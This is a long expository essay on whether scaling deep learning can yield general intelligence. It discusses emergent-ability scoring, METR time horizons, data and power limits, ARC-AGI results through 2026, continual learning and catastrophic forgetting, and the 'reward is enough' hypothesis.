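In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a test asks for a five-digit sum and gives no credit unless every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time will get the whole answer right on only 3% of questions. At 80% per digit it gets 33% of the answers right, and at 95% it gets 77%. The score seems to jump even though the skill improves steadily, and the jump disappears when the test gives partial credit for each digit.

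Other researchers found that this explanation doesn't cover every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams with smoother measures, such as the probability that a model gave to the correct option. The scores still stayed flat until the training loss fell below a threshold, then improved. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) offers a possible reason. On some tests, as models grow, they first get worse at the hard questions and better at the easy ones. These trends cancel out until the models start to improve on the hard questions too.

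*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models. Those trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations scored almost zero, and scores rose sharply above that level. The researchers fitted a trend to the weaker models, and it accurately predicted how the five best would do at every step of the reasoning except the last. They suspect that splitting the problems more finely would also remove the jump that remained at the last step, but they didn't test this. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) sensibly concludes that whether a jump is real depends on the task.

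A model may improve at the parts of a task long before it can complete the whole task. In the debate about general intelligence, critics therefore can't treat a score that stays at zero as proof of a limit, and supporters need to show that the parts are improving before they assume that a jump in the score is coming.

### The record of predicted walls

In 2020 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested GPT-3 on everyday reasoning. In one of their stories, a thirsty person with a cold pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. In January 2022 LeCun said in an interview that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. That March, Marcus argued in his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that scaling laws measure how well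 a model predicts words, not how well it understands them.

Later models easily handled both the juice and the table. GPT-4 came out a year after Marcus's essay and was much better than GPT-3 at most things. In 2022, Scott Alexander bet that by 2025 image generators would be able to draw complicated scenes correctly, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth. Three months later he announced that he had won. He had to retract this because the pictures weren't good enough, but he did win the bet in 2025.

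A model's success on a question it once failed is weak evidence of general progress, because developers read their critics and can train the model on that question. Exams with hundreds of new, difficult questions are a better test. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) introduced one that covers many academic subjects, and the best model at the time scored 8%. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026, using tools. The research group Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath exam in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version.

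Epoch AI also combines many tests into one index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored 170 on the mathematical tests but 164 on the programming ones, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

Marcus's general complaint that language models are unreliable has held up better, and the Google study of easy questions supports it. In May 2022 he also offered Elon Musk a bet on five things that AI would not be able to do by 2029, including turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs from an ordinary description, and working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. He now looks likely to be wrong about the proofs but fairly likely to be right about the cooking.

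Optimists have been wrong too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because computers would do better than them within five years, but hospitals still need radiologists.

The critics mostly went wrong by assuming that if existing models couldn't do something, no larger or better-trained model could. They rarely identified a mechanism that would have stopped models from improving.

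### How long a task can models complete?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a measure that remains useful after models master any one exam. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in programming, and measure or estimate how long each takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of one hour succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, and usually does better on shorter ones.

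| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which found that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. A working week is about 40 hours, so the models reached the top of that range months before the year ended. METR published its latest measurements in November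 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the current doubling time as about 3.6 months.

These numbers are much less exact than they look. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set, and it estimated the times for the rest. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

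Equal percentage increases in the length of tasks AI can complete aren't equally difficult either. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in task length after GPT-4 was within this easier range, but the growth from one hour to a week was not.

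The most damaging criticism is that METR's tasks are neater than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. Faisal reports that, under Naam's stricter standard of success on 80% of tasks, the models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend were 33 and 41 times as high. Part of the gap may come from the comparison, since Naam inferred the METR figures from a general index of ability and some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible. But it would take a lot of such errors to explain a factor of 33, and OpenAI reported that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original tasks.

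### Text, money and electricity

The scaling law also implies that growth could soon become impractical. By one of the DeepMind methods, a model with 1 trillion weights needs 26.5 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion weights needs 292 trillion. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the world had about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The larger model would need almost all of that text. By another of the DeepMind methods, it would need 1,425 trillion tokens, nearly five times the estimated supply.

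Developers can train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that using text up to four times is almost as good as using new text, but that the benefit of further repetition gradually disappears. Four passes would make the supply equivalent to about 1,200 trillion tokens. At a constant ratio of tokens to weights, that allows a model four times as large, which is not much when each row of the table above requires a tenfold increase.

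Money and electricity are also limited. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations per second, costs 2 dollars an hour and draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, which is roughly right for a leading chip of 2022.

| Model | Calculations | Cost of the chips' time | Power needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 220 million dollars | 64 megawatts |
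| 10 trillion weights | 1.75 × 10²⁸ | 24 billion dollars | 7 gigawatts |

Seven gigawatts is the output of about seven large nuclear reactors. Newer chips do more calculation for the same money and electricity, so the actual cost and power use would be lower. But the next step would need another hundredfold increase in computation, and chips don't improve that quickly.

Deep learning's need for money and electricity makes it look more like a rocket on a heavy planet, which could reach orbit only with a huge amount of fuel, than an airship, which could never reach orbit. Developers could run out of text to train on, but they have already found another training signal that partly replaces it.

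### The move to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the people most closely associated with scaling, told an AI conference that pre-training in its current form would end, because there is only one internet. By then developers were putting more of their effort into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model can learn from whether its program passes a test, without a person having written the program first. They were also letting models reason at length before answering, which uses more computing power for each question.

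Doubters count this as a concession, because supporters of the scaling hypothesis had said that larger models trained on more text would be enough, and the leading companies then changed their methods. This is a fair criticism of what people were predicting in 2020. It also supports a version of the claim that scale alone is not enough, since the models of 2026 are much more than enlarged copies of GPT-3. But the new methods are still deep learning and reinforcement learning, so their success counts against the doubters' claim about the whole approach. The methods also fit Sutton's essay very well, because they turn extra computing power into better results without adding human knowledge of each task.

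It is less clear how long the faster progress will last. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought a big increase in reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025. Progress that year was about 50% faster than the historical rate, but without very large jumps. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, expected the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers could cheaply increase reinforcement learning tenfold while it was a small part of the budget, but they can't keep doing that once it makes up a large part.

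There was no clear sign of such a slowdown by November 2026. The doubling time of 3.6 months is slightly longer than the 89 days that METR found in January, but METR had changed its tasks in between. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic that found no strong diminishing returns, with capabilities improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders can't check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

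The bigger uncertainty is about work that no automatic check can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some tasks of this kind from METR's November update. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR, and its staff didn't find any of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models have still improved somewhat at designing tests. METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The update has too few such tasks to show how fast models are improving at them.

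### What AI researchers thought in 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the best-known survey on this question in March 2025. In it, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed (AAAI, 2025). Of the survey's 475 respondents, about 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, roughly 20% were students, and 53% were in North America.

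The 76% figure may be based on far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Only about 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other systems with bodies. Researchers who volunteer for a survey may differ from those who don't. The respondents also answered before most of the progress in METR's table, when the best score on Humanity's Last Exam was still very low.

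The wording best fits the claim about scale, because a researcher could doubt that scaling up current approaches would work and still expect a new kind of neural network to succeed. Some respondents had wider doubts, and 62% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of any system that reasoned as well as a person. Built-in symbolic methods appear to make up a much smaller share of the strongest systems of 2026, though these systems can write symbolic programs for themselves.

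## Learning new tasks from few examples and keeping what is learned

Critics of deep learning often complain that networks need far more examples than people do, and that a language model stops learning when its developers finish training it. Neither complaint depends on the model's size. Results from 2026 greatly weakened the first complaint but did much less to answer the second.

### Why gradient descent needs so many examples

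By age 13, a child has heard fewer than 100 million words, according to the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on about that much text. DeepMind's Chinchilla learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, roughly 10,000 times as much.

One reason is that gradient descent has to take small steps, because the slopes it calculates are accurate only near the current weights. The taxi network first predicted a fare of 4 euros, and a step size of 0.01 moved it towards the correct 7. With a step size of 0.1, w₁ would jump from 1 to 3.4 and w₂ from 2 to 3.2. The network would then predict 21.76 euros, and the loss would rise from 9 to 218. Developers therefore let each batch of examples change the weights only slightly, so a fact usually has to appear many times during training before a model learns it reliably.

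Another reason is that an untrained network has random weights and hardly any built-in assumptions. Someone taking a first taxi ride in a foreign city already assumes that longer rides cost more and that the colour of the car doesn't matter. An untrained network with inputs for distance and colour would need data from enough rides to rule colour out. Pre-training gives a network many such assumptions, so it can learn a related task much faster.

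### Learning from the prompt

Given a prompt with two examples, "lamp → pmal" and "bird → drib", followed by "stone →", a good language model will answer "enots" without any change to its weights.

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic worked out part of how in-context learning happens. They found components in transformers, which they called induction heads, that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. If a story has already mentioned "Aunt Petronella", the next "Aunt" makes "Petronella" more likely, even if the name was rare in training. These components formed early in training, just as the models suddenly became better at using their context. Gradient descent, which learns slowly, had therefore produced a mechanism for learning quickly from context.

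In-context learning seems to be a mixture of retrieval and learning, with more learning in larger models. Doubters say it is only retrieval. They think the examples in a prompt just activate a pattern the model learned in training, and that the model would fail at a really new task. Sewon Min and colleagues found good evidence for this in 2022. Models given examples with randomly chosen answers did almost as well as models given correct ones, so the examples must mainly have indicated which familiar task to do. But in 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the answers, so that positive film reviews carried the label "negative". Small models mostly kept giving the usual labels, while large ones gave the reversed labels, a rule they could only have got from the prompt.

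### One ARC puzzle

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles so that retrieval would not be enough. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the solver sees only a few examples. Here is the first example from one of the puzzles he published in 2019, with G for green, Y for yellow and a dot for black:

```
Input              Output
. . . . . .        . . . . . .
. . G . . .        . . G . . .
. G . G . .        . G Y G . .
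. . G . G .        . . G Y G .
. . . G . .        . . . G . .
. . . . . .        . . . . . .
```

The examples in this puzzle fit the rule that a black square turns yellow if every path from it to the edge of the grid, moving up, down or sideways, crosses green. In one small example, only two black squares turn yellow, and each has green squares on all four sides. A simpler rule, that any black square with four green neighbours turns yellow, would explain that example but not the larger ones. In some of those, every black square inside a green loop turns yellow, including the ones in the middle that touch no green. Green shapes with a gap stay empty. The solver then applies the rule to a new grid and gets credit only if every square is right.

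The puzzle requires no language and almost no knowledge beyond what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea of an object.

### Three versions of the test

The latest AI scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the human scores for the older tests come from its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

| Version | What it tests | People | An earlier AI score | Best AI score by November 2026 |
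|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Finding a rule from a few examples | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Rules with several interacting parts | At least two testers solved each task | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5, 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Exploring games without instructions | People can solve every game | Below 1% (GPT-5.5, May 2026) | 100% |

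The human result for ARC-AGI-2 combines the attempts of two to ten people on each task, so a typical person would score less than 100%.

ARC-AGI-1 is the best example of a test on which scaling alone made little progress. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and four years later GPT-4o, the product of a far larger effort, scored only 5%. Scores rose quickly once systems began to use more computation on each puzzle. In 2024 Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at MIT made extra examples by rotating and recolouring a puzzle's grids, then briefly trained a model on them before it answered. A model with 8 billion weights scored 53% on the public puzzles this way. That December OpenAI's o3-preview, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

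Chollet's team built ARC-AGI-2 to resist blind searching through possible rules. The most successful approach in 2025 was refinement, in which a system proposes a rule, often as a short program, tests it on the examples, and corrects it until the rule reproduces them all before answering. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that a refinement system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at $30 a task. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 a task, and the winner of that year's contest scored 24% at about $0.20 a task.

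A year later, four teams passed 85% in the same contest, and the best reached 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Entries must run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that one entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four modest graphics chips for twelve hours. Its base model had taken far more computing to train, but solving a puzzle no longer takes a huge amount of search.

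### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game behaves and plan. The score also depends on how many actions the player takes, so a system can't do well by trying everything. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still below 1% in May, when the ARC Prize team analysed 160 of their attempts.

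Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on games that OpenAI could not have seen beforehand in the public set. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public to find how many actions people need. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, found that Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had doubted the models, and before the launch it wrongly predicted that AI systems would be less sample-efficient than people, needing more exploration even when they solved a game.

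Astra was still expensive. The 99.9% run cost 18,817 dollars, while human testers received about 13 dollars for each game they attempted.

ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's harness also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on how much it reasoned, and at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting with OpenAI's. The older GPT-5.6 had also scored higher with OpenAI's harness, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes that improvement to keeping past reasoning and condensing the context.

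OpenAI's harness for GPT-6.2 Astra contains no knowledge of the games. It mostly preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next, which people also retain, so the title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should also succeed with only its own notes, and no system does so reliably. By December, the best score with the standard harness was 81.2%, from Claude Fable 5.2, while Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with OpenAI's.

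### New ability or practice for the test?

Supporters of deep learning can argue from this history that researchers found a real gap and then closed it. The test games were hidden and each had its own mechanics, so no model could have retrieved the solutions. Skeptics can argue that developers practised on similar tasks until the tests no longer measured what they were meant to. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* argues that laboratories tune their systems to ARC's particular logic.

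OpenAI trained o3-preview on 75% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. In 2025 the ARC Prize team noticed Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think using ARC's standard number code for colours, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, so its training data must have included a lot of ARC material. *ARC Prize 2025* describes this as a kind of overfitting that depends on knowledge of the field, in which the model hasn't memorised the answers but still does better than it would in an equally new field that its training didn't cover.

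The scores of weaker models also support the skeptics. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. If doing well on ARC-AGI-2 required a general ability to learn new rules, the model should have got further in ARC-AGI-3's games. Some of the drop may come from having to remember a long series of moves, since GPT-5.6 tripled its score without learning anything new.

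Some tasks in the older tests don't require a neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a purely symbolic program that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for a few thousandths of a cent each. Its designers gave it useful ideas about grids, and it searches for the simplest program that fits the examples.

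However, some very small networks have done surprisingly well with little training data. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on only about a thousand puzzles, including the worked examples of the ones it would have to solve. CompressARC starts with random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve, yet it solves 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize. These networks can only solve ARC puzzles, but they show that gradient descent doesn't always need enormous numbers of examples, so sample inefficiency is not a fixed limit on deep learning.

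The best explanation probably combines the two readings. Practice may have taught the models how to explore small grid worlds, much as playing video games teaches people, and they then learned each hidden game for themselves. The claim that such systems can only retrieve what they have seen is therefore no longer credible. It remains uncertain how well they learn in settings less structured than a game with fixed rules and a definite goal. Marcus says the key question is how robust Astra's symbolic models of the games are.

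### What Chollet now thinks

*François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* summarises an August 2024 talk in which Chollet argued that language models could not scale to general intelligence and that their progress in weak areas came from superficial, brittle fixes. He has also said that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated that remark in October 2026 in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, but Chollet made it before o3-preview existed, so it is not evidence of what he thinks of Astra.

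He changed part of his view after o3-preview. In January 2025, in a passage that Willison quotes, he wrote that a system that passes ARC has "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning it can do more than apply memorised skills. He added that passing is little evidence of how close the system is to human intelligence. Later that year, in the summary of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he still maintained that large-scale pre-training had "plateaued on true generalization". The later results are compatible with that claim, because the improvements came largely from reinforcement learning and from work done on each puzzle.

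Chollet reviewed ARC Prize's September 2026 report on Astra before publication. It calls the model a step change and meaningful progress towards generalization, but not AGI, because the games are closed worlds with predictable rules. His company, Ndea, is working on program synthesis, in which a system learns by finding programs that explain its data. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, he expects this to be a more efficient route to AGI than scaling language models. He now seems to object mainly that deep learning is inefficient and unproven at invention, a much weaker objection than the one he made in 2024. ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, will test whether systems can create new ideas.

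### Why new learning damages old learning

Astra can work out a game in a few dozen moves, but it keeps nothing after the session ends unless a program saves its notes. Developers could instead train the model on what it has just done. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989 after a network that had learned to add one to a number lost that skill while learning to add two.

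The taxi network shows why this happens. Suppose it has learned that a 2-kilometre ride costs 7 euros, and is then trained on a second city where the same ride costs 4. Gradient descent lowers the weights until the prediction is 4, and the network no longer predicts the first city's fares. A larger network, with an input for the city, could store both sets of fares. But many of its weights would affect both, and gradient descent adjusts them to fit the current training examples. The loss includes errors on the first city only if some of its rides are still in the training data.

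Developers can therefore prevent forgetting by mixing old examples with new ones, which is roughly what they do when they train a new model. But this is too slow and expensive to repeat after every conversation. Other methods penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, or give new tasks their own weights.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A network that trains for long enough can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues published the best-known demonstration in Nature in 2024. They made a long series of tasks from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each task, a network learned from 1,200 small pictures to distinguish two kinds of object before moving on to a new pair. The researchers tested it only on the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs did not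 lower its score. The network was right about 89% of the time on early tasks but only 77% by the 2,000th, no better than a network without hidden layers.

The taxi network shows one way a network can lose its ability to learn. If a bad step made w₁ negative, the network would replace every result with zero and predict a fare of zero for any distance. Both slopes would then also be zero, so no future ride could change the weights. Units in larger networks can get stuck at zero in the same way, and the remaining units become more alike and their weights grow too large.

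Dohare's group largely solved the problem in these experiments with a method they call continual backpropagation. It is ordinary training, except that it regularly resets a tiny share of the least useful units to new random values. The network then kept learning well for thousands of tasks.

A related problem is that more pre-training can make a language model perform worse after later training. In 2025 Jacob Springer and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same further training to follow instructions, the version with more pre-training did over 2% worse on several standard tests. The researchers concluded that long pre-training had made the model more sensitive to changes in its weights.

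Loss of plasticity is a good reason not to expect standard networks to keep improving if they are trained forever. But a small change to the usual algorithm prevented it, so it is a poor argument against deep learning as a whole.

### Can a system imitate its way to learning?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raises a more fundamental objection in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). He considers a network that learns the video game Breakout by reinforcement learning, improving over a million rounds of training. Suppose someone trains a transformer to imitate the complete record of this process and then freezes its weights. The transformer may play like a beginner or an expert. But to imitate the learning itself, it would have to reproduce the effects of a million changes to the other network's weights without changing its own. Byrnes thinks this is hopeless in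 practice.

His argument also applies beyond video games. People write text while they are learning, and pre-training teaches a model to imitate that text but not to go through the changes that learning makes in the writer's brain.

Byrnes proposes training a language model on data with linear algebra and everything that depends on it removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. The concepts in linear algebra build on each other, so a reader can't understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices. A transformer has a limited number of layers, and each layer can build only on the ones below it, which limits how many steps in understanding it can take before it has to produce the next token. While a student's brain changes over weeks of studying the books, the model has to approach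 them "with fresh eyes" at every token.

Another commenter, Alex, objected that the model can write down what it has understood. Those words are fed back into the bottom layer, so the model can start from the conclusion when it produces the next token, and reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that suit it. Byrnes answered that such notes are only a longer textbook, which doesn't help someone who can't understand it. Alex accepted that current models would probably fail the linear algebra test but thought that larger ones might pass. A third participant found Byrnes convincing but argued that the real problem was the transformer's limited depth, which would remain under any kind of training.

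A weaker form of the experiment is possible with rare languages. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a prompt containing a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model learned in context to translate into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. But Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all of the benefit in such experiments came from the book's translated sentences rather than its explanations of grammar. This is what Byrnes would expect, since matching sentences is much easier than building a system of new concepts.

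Some of Byrnes's other evidence is out of date. He wrote that models do badly when the prompt contains a lot of complicated, connected material unlike anything in their training. Since then, models have completed tasks that take a skilled person a week, and in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Byrnes could reply that a new proof can use old concepts, or that Alpöge supplied whatever was missing. But he now has to explain why models have often succeeded at long, original work while their weights stayed fixed.

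### Getting by with notes

Many researchers think models can get most of the benefits of continual learning without changing their weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that longer contexts, saved notes and better use of them will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Results from the ARC contest support this. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard without any training on the test games. It kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The winner of the contest's paper prize kept a complete history of what a model had seen and done, and let the model search it with code.

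Notes don't always help. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, kept bringing up an irrelevant note about apples that Claude ignored. Long contexts also use a lot of memory, because a transformer stores numbers for every earlier token. *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (O'Neill and Partridge, 2026) points out that these numbers can soon take up more memory than the model's weights. Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes for the weights and about 0.33 megabytes for each token, so the stored numbers take up as much memory as the weights after roughly 430,000 tokens, or a few long novels. Newer designs store less per token, but the total still grows with everything the model reads, whereas weights can absorb new experience without getting bigger.

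Periodic retraining is the slowest alternative. A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that a series of models does learn from its mistakes, because developers use the failures of one version to train the next. But the company does as much of this learning as the model, and the process can't teach an assistant the habits of one office within days.

### Changing the weights during use

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes a field divided over continual learning at the end of 2025. Ilya Sutskever and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considered the lack of it a major gap. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought it might be easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it satisfactorily in 2026.

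Several methods let a model update its weights from new material. In SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT published in 2025, the model reads a passage, writes its own study notes and trains on them. Reinforcement learning rewards notes that help the model answer questions without the passage.

| What the model trained on | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
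| The passage itself | 33.5% |
| Its own notes, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% |

The notes helped far more than the original text, but the model gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta tried to reduce forgetting by giving a model a large bank of memory slots and letting each new fact change only the few slots most specific to it. When the model learned new facts by ordinary training, its score on a set of older questions fell by 89%. The score fell by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, and by 11% with the memory slots. In February 2026, the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces the added weights that would otherwise take many steps of training.

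*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that such research may bring weight-based continual learning sooner than people assume. So far the results are mostly about remembering facts, which is the easier half of the problem. Byrnes doesn't count Doc-to-LoRA as real continual learning, because storing a document isn't the same as coming to understand a new subject. He also says that if a program succeeded by collecting data and retraining a model in a loop, the learning would come from the loop and not from imitation. That may be right, but such a program would still use deep learning. His argument is therefore strongest against language models with fixed weights and doesn't establish the claim about deep learning as a whole.

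### A demonstration that would settle it

The useful experiment that would take the fewest resources comes from an exchange under Byrnes's essay about systems that supposedly learn how to learn by imitating another learner. A commenter offered one such system as a counterexample because it improved faster than its teacher. Byrnes replied that it might simply have copied strategies the teacher discovered later in training, and the commenter conceded the point. To rule this out, researchers could show the imitator only the early part of the teacher's progress. If it then discovered better strategies than any it had been shown, it would have learned more than how to play the game.

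The linear algebra test would be harder to arrange. Removing everything that depends on linear algebra from the training data would remove much of modern science, and too little text survives from before its invention to train a strong model. Researchers could instead invent a subject with its own terms and several layers of theorems, and check whether a model could extend it after reading a textbook on it.

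Neither experiment would test whether learning lasts. One way to test that would be to have a system work for a year at a company whose software and procedures are not in its training data. By the end, it should do new work there much better than a fresh copy with access to the same documents, still be able to do the jobs it learned in the first month, and learn its next job at least as quickly as the fresh copy. If the fresh copy caught up as soon as it received the first system's notes, notes would be enough for that job, and the company would hardly care that the weights had never changed.

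## Reinforcement learning and discovery beyond human data

A model that learns to predict text can learn what people have written. To find a new theorem or a better battery material, it has to try things that nobody has written about and learn which work. Supporters of reinforcement learning think the method makes this possible, because a reward measures how well a system did without showing it what to do.

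### A single reward

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a theory of intelligence. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and three colleagues at DeepMind, including Sutton, proposed that intelligence and all the abilities that go with it can arise from maximising one reward in a complex environment. They imagine an agent that receives a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it would have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help and perhaps found a company.

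Silver and colleagues claim that language, social skills and general intelligence would appear as by-products of pursuing almost any reward in a rich enough world. This is a much stronger claim than saying that an ability can be produced by rewarding it directly, for example by rewarding grammatical sentences.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the hypothesis so vague that it was almost meaningless, and complained that it lacked specific evidence. The criticism is mostly fair. If a pebble collector never became intelligent, a supporter could always blame a dull environment or a weak learning algorithm.

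The hypothesis also leaves open how long the learning would take. An agent that starts with random movements will pick up some pebbles by chance, but it will practically never found a company that way, and it gets no reward for partial progress. Silver and colleagues do not guarantee sample efficiency, and they admit that learning will fail in some artificial environments. They answer that an agent can learn from more than its reward, for example by predicting what it will see next or by watching others. Evolution produced intelligence using something like a single measure of success, but it took hundreds of millions of years.

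Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to the reward being a single number. A weighted sum, which Silver's group had suggested as a way to combine several goals, can miss good compromises. Suppose a delivery robot can learn three driving styles. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, another scores 0 and 10, and a balanced style scores 4 and 4. An owner who cares most about the worse of the two scores would choose the balanced style. A robot that maximises a weighted average would never choose it, because the balanced style always averages 4, while one of the extreme styles averages at least 5 whatever the weights.

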